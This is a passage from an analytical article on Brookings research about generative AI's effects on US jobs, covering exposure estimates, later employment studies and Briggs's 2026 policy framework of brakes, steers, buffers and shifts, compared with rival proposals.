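The report sets three priorities. The first is to establish what a responsible employer does when it introduces AI. The report suggests that employers should involve workers in the design, share the gains from higher productivity, and help people whose jobs disappear. It found no accepted standard for any of this, though several organizations had begun work on one, including the Partnership on AI, which had published guidelines, and JUST Capital, a business-focused nonprofit on whose board Briggs now sits.

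The second priority is to give workers more influence where unions are weak. The report cites California's Fast Food Council, which brings employers and workers together to set standards for a whole industry, and the works councils common in Europe. It also suggests that governments could attach requirements for worker voice to their contracts and grants.

The third is public policy. Briggs and his co-authors acknowledged that they did not yet know what government should do. It is hard to write a law that separates good automation from bad. Their most practical idea was for government to set an example in its own offices. About 24 million people work in the public sector, and nearly a third of government workers belong to a union, so agencies could work with employees who already have representatives to test ways of introducing AI.

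Kinder, Muro and Briggs made their argument to voters in a TIME essay, *The AI Revolution Is Coming for Your Non-Union Job* (2024), published the same day as the report and less than a month before the presidential election. Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were both courting union members, but according to the essay, neither had addressed what generative AI would do to jobs. The three writers wanted voters to learn whether the candidates understood the problem, but did not propose a particular law.

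They also told employers that involving workers in new technology is good for business, because workers know things about their jobs that managers do not. Yet almost no companies were doing it. The essay points to pressure for short-term earnings, especially at publicly traded companies, that leads many chief executives to focus on cutting labor costs. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the business case will not persuade many companies without pressure from unions or government.

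### Limits of the estimates

The report called its analysis a "rough-draft speculation" and listed its weaknesses in an appendix. Task ratings can exaggerate AI's effects because they ignore legal risks, privacy concerns and customers who prefer to deal with a person. They can also miss a threat to a whole occupation. For example, a fashion model scores low because AI cannot wear clothes or pose, but a retailer can replace the model with a generated image. The ratings also leave out changes in job quality and new occupations that AI may create.

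The estimates also describe GPT-4 and do not project what later models could do. Raters were told to assume a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and lacked facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. By late 2026, the leading models work as agents that use other software, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many tasks that once needed added software would now count as directly exposed. If that were true of all four E2 tasks in the invented occupation, its score would rise from 53 to 75 percent. The 2024 figures therefore probably understate what AI can now do in offices, and are more useful for comparing occupations than for measuring the total effect.

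OpenAI supplied the ratings of its own product used for the report, and Pamela Mishkin, a co-author of *GPTs are GPTs*, advised the Brookings team. Microsoft, Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, funded the work. The report discloses all of this, and Brookings states that each publication "represents the sole views of its author(s)". Technology companies benefit from the impression that their products can transform most office work, although the report's call for stronger unions does not obviously favor them. The report also praises a partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, as a promising example. The best safeguard is that Eloundou and colleagues published their rating instructions and formula, so others can repeat the ratings.

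### What later studies found

Researchers have since used the same scores to study which workers could cope with losing a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 356 occupations on workers' savings, age, transferable skills, and the density of the places where they work. Muro helped present the results in a Brookings report, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers.

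Another 6.1 million workers had both high exposure and low capacity to adapt. Most did clerical or administrative work, and 86 percent were women. This supports the 2024 report's concern about women in office jobs, but the group at greatest risk is much smaller than the 19 million people in office support. A weakness of the measure of capacity to adapt is that it relies mainly on studies of local layoffs, where workers could look for similar work elsewhere. Transferable office skills would be worth less if AI reduced many kinds of office work at once.

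Payroll records offer more direct evidence of what has happened to jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI with GPT-4's ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data showed no sign of widespread job loss.

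Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks.

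The authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Higher interest rates are unlikely to explain all of the gap, because it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Some other researchers blame them because job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

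Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Both results could be correct if young people who cannot get a job exposed to AI take other work, perhaps outside the career they trained for.

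There is less evidence on clerical workers. A Brookings review of research from 2025 and early 2026 called the findings on AI and jobs inconclusive, and noted that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use of AI. The 2024 report may have been right about what AI could do in clerical work but expected employers to use it sooner than they did. It also raised the possibility that demand for junior employees would fall while senior ones became more productive. Its exposure scores could not show this because they are the same for everyone in an occupation, whatever their age.

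If the main effect so far is reduced hiring, worker voice may need to take a different form. A union or works council at a single company represents people who already work there, not graduates the company never hires. Hollywood writers partly avoided this problem because their guild bargains for the whole industry and its members constantly move between jobs. For most office workers, protecting entry-level jobs would probably require industry-wide agreements or government action.

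## The 2026 framework for responding to AI's effects on work

In 2024 Briggs and his co-authors admitted that they did not yet know what government should do about AI and jobs. By mid-2026 politicians, economists and AI companies had suggested many answers. Briggs, now writing alone, grouped the possible responses into four types in *Getting to all-of-the-above*, which Brookings published on June 29, 2026. He calls the types brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. He argued that the country will need all four, but he did not propose a new program.

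### Many proposals and no plan

Briggs starts with a Washington Post article of June 2, 2026, about five ideas for surviving a possible "AI jobs apocalypse". They included more generous unemployment insurance, a tax on companies' use of AI, and public funds that would give everyone a share of the wealth AI creates. He calls the wider debate "a soup, not a plan", because the ideas address different problems and would take very different amounts of time. Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces income, but not the sense of purpose many people get from work, and a wealth fund would distribute money without giving anyone a job.

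Briggs warns against Americans' tendency to look for a single remedy, such as training everyone for "the jobs of the future", and to dismiss hardship as an unavoidable part of progress. On the second point, he draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who concluded four decades ago that an unfortunate condition becomes a political problem only when enough people believe it must change. AI's effect on jobs seems to have become such a problem since the 2024 election. In the polls Briggs averaged, about three-quarters of adults feared that AI would cause job losses.

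Briggs wants measures that can survive a change of government. His models are Social Security and Medicare, along with the recent growth of paid apprenticeships, which both parties support.

### Four premises

Briggs builds the framework on four premises, each of which leads to one type of response. The first is that AI could disrupt jobs on a large scale, but that organizational friction has mostly held it back so far, because companies take time to reorganize their work around any new technology. In his view, the price of AI tools, labor law and workers' bargaining power have done little to slow companies down, so disruption could increase as they learn, and he argues for brakes for this reason. The premise is hard to test, because employment would also have held up if AI were not yet able to replace many workers.

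He then argues that employers can choose among many ways to use AI, which makes steers possible. For example, manufacturers have often let workers help adapt new machines, which Thomas Kochan of MIT calls "giving wisdom to the machine".

Briggs also expects the effects to be uneven. Electric power took decades to spread through the economy. AI is spreading faster, but it does some tasks very well and fails at others that look similar, so it will affect some industries and regions long before others. They will need better buffers than the federal government gave workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

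His last premise is that the stakes are high enough to reconsider how much people work for pay and who owns the wealth that AI creates. This is as much a value judgment as a forecast, and it is the basis for the shifts he proposes.

### Brakes and steers

Several states had already passed or proposed such measures. Their status here is as of June 2026, and legislatures may have acted on the bills since.

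Brakes slow the replacement of workers by AI, mainly to gain time. Briggs distinguishes this from slowing AI itself. For example, a clinic that must employ human therapists could still use AI to write up their notes.

In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. Legislators then introduced copies of these laws in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. California legally defined community college faculty as human beings. It also banned advertising that gives products the titles of licensed health professionals, and Oregon did the same for nurses' titles.

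Another California law, from 2024, requires human judgment when an algorithm shapes a sensitive decision, such as whether a health insurer will pay for care. A politically mixed group of states has since passed similar laws. Briggs hopes that such laws will grow into broader rules for designing work around people, but he concedes that relatively few people have ever made decisions about parole, child welfare or public benefits. Keeping a person in charge of those decisions protects the public more than it protects jobs.

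Some pending bills would affect more workers. They would require employers to assess the effects of automation before changing the core of a job, or bar employers from making workers train AI on their own voice, likeness or art.

Steers influence the choices of workers and employers. Those aimed at workers encourage more people to enter occupations that are short of staff and harder to automate, such as skilled nursing and the building trades. Briggs considers this one of the most useful steps available now, but he warns that these careers are not "future-proof" and that many young people have learned to look down on the trades. Governments could also use taxes and their own purchasing to reward employers for using AI in ways that make workers more valuable.

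New York legislators have introduced several bills to tax companies that replace workers or to deny those companies subsidies. Briggs counts these as early steers because they try to influence employers' decisions. But he also describes Bill Gates's "robot tax", proposed nearly a decade earlier, as a way to slow automation. The two taxes would work in much the same way, so such a tax is both a brake and a steer.

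### Buffers and shifts

Buffers reduce the harm after someone loses work or income. Unemployment insurance is the most familiar, but it was designed for a 20th-century industrial economy. Briggs wants buffers that people can use several times in a career. One candidate is wage insurance, which The Hill describes as temporary payments to workers who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. Another is a right to retraining. New Jersey legislators have introduced the most bills on this, while a federal version from before the pandemic has stalled.

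Governments may have to set up buffers before they have clear evidence of job losses. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession. The article also calls the evidence for wage insurance promising, but its example, Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, is a different scheme that makes up part of the pay workers lose when their employer cuts hours instead of dismissing people.

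Shifts change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth. They would usually take the longest, though Briggs thinks some could enter mainstream politics quickly. Employers in several advanced economies have been testing a four-day week for more than a decade, yet people who discuss AI and jobs rarely mention the results. Briggs calls these trials encouraging for productivity and well-being, but he gives no figures.

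Public wealth funds are another example. In a white paper that did not endorse specific proposals, OpenAI described a fund that would give the public a stake in AI companies. Its competitor Anthropic has argued for capital accounts for every American. People would receive this money whether or not they had lost a job to AI, which distinguishes a wealth fund from a buffer.

How much shifts matter depends on how much human work AI can replace. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) considers that AI could become a general substitute for human labor, and cites economic models in which output doubles but wages collapse. In that case, there would be few safe occupations to steer people toward, retraining would seldom lead to a better job, and income from sources other than work would become much more important.

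### The framework applied to one worker

Suppose a 55-year-old payroll clerk earns $50,000 a year at a small-town hospital and has little savings. The hospital buys an AI system that can do most of her work. She resembles the clerical workers whom Manning and colleagues identified as exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. The measures and amounts below are invented.

| Type | Measure | What it does for the clerk | What it leaves unsolved |
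|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | The hospital must assess the effect on jobs before it installs the system | She has several more months of pay and time to plan | The hospital can still dismiss her afterward |
| Steer | The state denies subsidies to employers that replace workers | The hospital trains her to check the system's work and settle pay disputes | The hospital may need only one such person, where it used to have three clerks |
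| Buffer | Wage insurance covers half of any fall in pay for two years | She takes a job at $38,000 and receives another $6,000 a year | The payments stop after two years |
| Shift | A public wealth fund pays every adult $1,000 a year | She receives $1,000 whether or not she keeps her job | The payment replaces a twelfth of the wages she lost |

No single measure is enough for her, which supports Briggs's case for combining them. The framework offers less to the young person the hospital would have hired as its next clerk. Reduced hiring may be AI's main effect so far, but a rule against replacing workers may not apply when an employer leaves a retiree's job unfilled. A person with no work history also usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, and would have no earlier wage to insure. Briggs recognizes the problem of "missing jobs", yet most of his state examples protect people who already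 have jobs. A first-time applicant would gain more from steers toward occupations with shortages, or from shifts.

### Training and state capacity

Training is the most popular response to AI and the centerpiece of the Trump administration's policy on AI and jobs. The centrist think tank Third Way also puts it first, and its *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills the "most powerful defense against technological disruption". Briggs agrees that training is important but objects that it does not create good jobs for the people who complete it. He points to the decline of manufacturing and to more recent trainees who finished with heavy debts and no work.

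The record of trade adjustment assistance, the federal program for workers displaced by foreign trade, supports him. According to *Adjusting to Automation*, only 37 percent of participants who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for. This suggests that the program often prepared people for the wrong jobs. It does not show that the training was useless, because some of the others may have found good jobs in other occupations.

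Briggs also criticizes how the United States pays for training. The country spends a smaller share of its economy on training than other advanced countries do, and gets poor results. Most of the subsidy helps teenagers and young adults attend college, and little goes to apprenticeships or courses for older workers. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends supporting several kinds of retraining instead of relying on one, and unemployment insurance that replaces more of a lost paycheck. This would help with the quality of training, but not with a shortage of jobs.

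These weaknesses lead Briggs to what he calls the "central, underlying issue" of state capacity, government's ability to carry out its policies effectively. All four types depend on it. For example, officials would have to check employers' automation assessments and pay wage insurance on time. Briggs argues that when agencies fail at such work, people lose trust in government and become more receptive to easy answers.

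Governments also need better information, because researchers who track AI's effects still rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, and several state bills would require employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. But the explanations employers disclose may be unreliable. Meta cited a shift to AI when it laid off 8,000 people in May 2026, and critics have accused technology companies of blaming AI for cuts that really follow from earlier overhiring.

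Briggs wants governments to plan for several possible futures instead of waiting for certainty. He praises New York's new FutureWorks Commission, made up of business leaders, labor leaders and policy experts, and urges other states to create their own.

Briggs emphasizes state capacity and thinks government performs poorly, yet a program that used all four types in his framework would be demanding to run. Officials with limited staff might do better to choose a few measures and run them well, but Briggs does not say which ones.

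### Costs, politics and the case for a vocabulary

Briggs does not say what any measure would cost, or estimate how many jobs or how much income it would save. He also leaves the politics of the options out of his report. A legislator could learn from the framework that a retraining bill does not address employers' decisions, but could not use it to decide whether to spend $1 billion on wage insurance or on nursing courses.

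Briggs's defense is that a shared vocabulary has to come first, because people in the debate are "largely talking past each other". The categories help with this, even though they overlap. Briggs classifies training as a buffer, for example, but a nursing course also steers people toward a safer occupation. Labeling each policy correctly matters less than whether the policies together cover the period before a job loss as well as after it.

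Starting with vocabulary made the most sense when the debate was new. More detailed plans have since appeared. For example, economist Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the costs of a single buffer. Policymakers need that kind of work before they can choose among the measures Briggs lists.

### Rival approaches

The closest alternative is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), published four months earlier by the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at Brookings. The paper concentrates on what Briggs would call steers. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable" (The Hamilton Project, *Building pro-worker AI*, 2026), and sort technological change into five categories to identify which kinds are likely to qualify.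 Their definition gives policymakers a way to judge a particular AI tool, which Briggs's four types do not, but it offers little to a clerk whose employer has already automated her job.

Some proposals in Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* also appear in Briggs's report, such as changing the tax code to treat spending on workers and capital more equally. The Brookings paper also proposes discouraging "expertise theft" by giving workers more control over the use of their skills and creative output. Both reports say that government cannot do everything. "It needs to be a collective effort," Acemoglu said at an event reported by The Hamilton Project. The reports are not entirely independent, since Briggs cites the paper and Autor commented on drafts of his report.

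Acemoglu and his co-authors would loosen some licensing rules so that more people could do expert work with AI's help, while several of the state laws that Briggs welcomes rely on professional boundaries to keep AI out. A state could do both by letting nurses use AI to do some of a doctor's work while still requiring that a human do it. But professions that gain protection from AI may also use that protection to exclude other workers.

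Other writers begin with the kind of society they want. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* describes a future in which the gains from AI pay for smaller school classes and more nurses and care workers, all of them human. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* makes the economic dignity of workers and families the goal, rather than a universal basic income. Briggs values dignity and purpose too, but he does not rank his goals, so his framework gives little help when they conflict.

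A more basic objection is that labor markets will adjust without most of these measures. Briggs attributes a version of this view to "techno-optimists", who expect the economic damage largely to resolve itself. Some evidence supports this view, since total employment has held up and earlier technologies created new kinds of work. Acting early also has drawbacks, because a tax on replacing workers could discourage investment, and a brake could delay better or cheaper services even if the feared job losses never came.

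This objection is stronger against brakes than against buffers. If few people lose work or income, few will claim wage insurance, and the program will cost little. Filling shortages of nurses and electricians would also be useful however AI affects jobs. And a labor market can recover overall while some towns do not, as happened in many places that depended on heavy industry.

Many policy writers therefore favor some action now, but disagree about how much. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) argues that the case for starting does not depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise argues that uncertainty does not justify delay. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* is more cautious and calls for targeted, adaptive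 policy "rather than sweeping intervention". Briggs also expects uneven effects, but he wants to keep sweeping options available in case targeted ones fail.

None of these works appears to be a reply to Briggs. His report seems to have drawn no published response by early December 2026, and he seems to have published nothing further on the subject.

### Funding and current posts

The Ford Foundation, the James Irvine Foundation and Omidyar Network paid for the 2026 report. Unlike the 2024 report, it lists no technology company among its funders. But Briggs used to work at Ford, and he quotes one of its staff, Sarita Gupta, in support of changing the tax code. He also cites JUST Capital as one of several nonprofits working on companies' use of AI. JUST Capital confirms that he sits on its board, but the report's disclosures do not include this. The reference to JUST Capital is brief, and none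 of his main arguments depends on it.

Briggs's Brookings profile also lists board seats at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Dēmos and One Fair Wage. An undated speaker biography from the US Hispanic Chamber of Commerce lists him as executive in residence at Johns Hopkins University's new School of Government and Policy. The university does not appear to have announced this, and his Brookings profile does not mention it. He is also absent from an undated draft of the school's faculty list, though such a list might omit an executive in residence. His earlier visiting fellowship at the university's SNF Agora Institute, which the National Academy of Public Administration dates to 2021 and 2022, is better documented.
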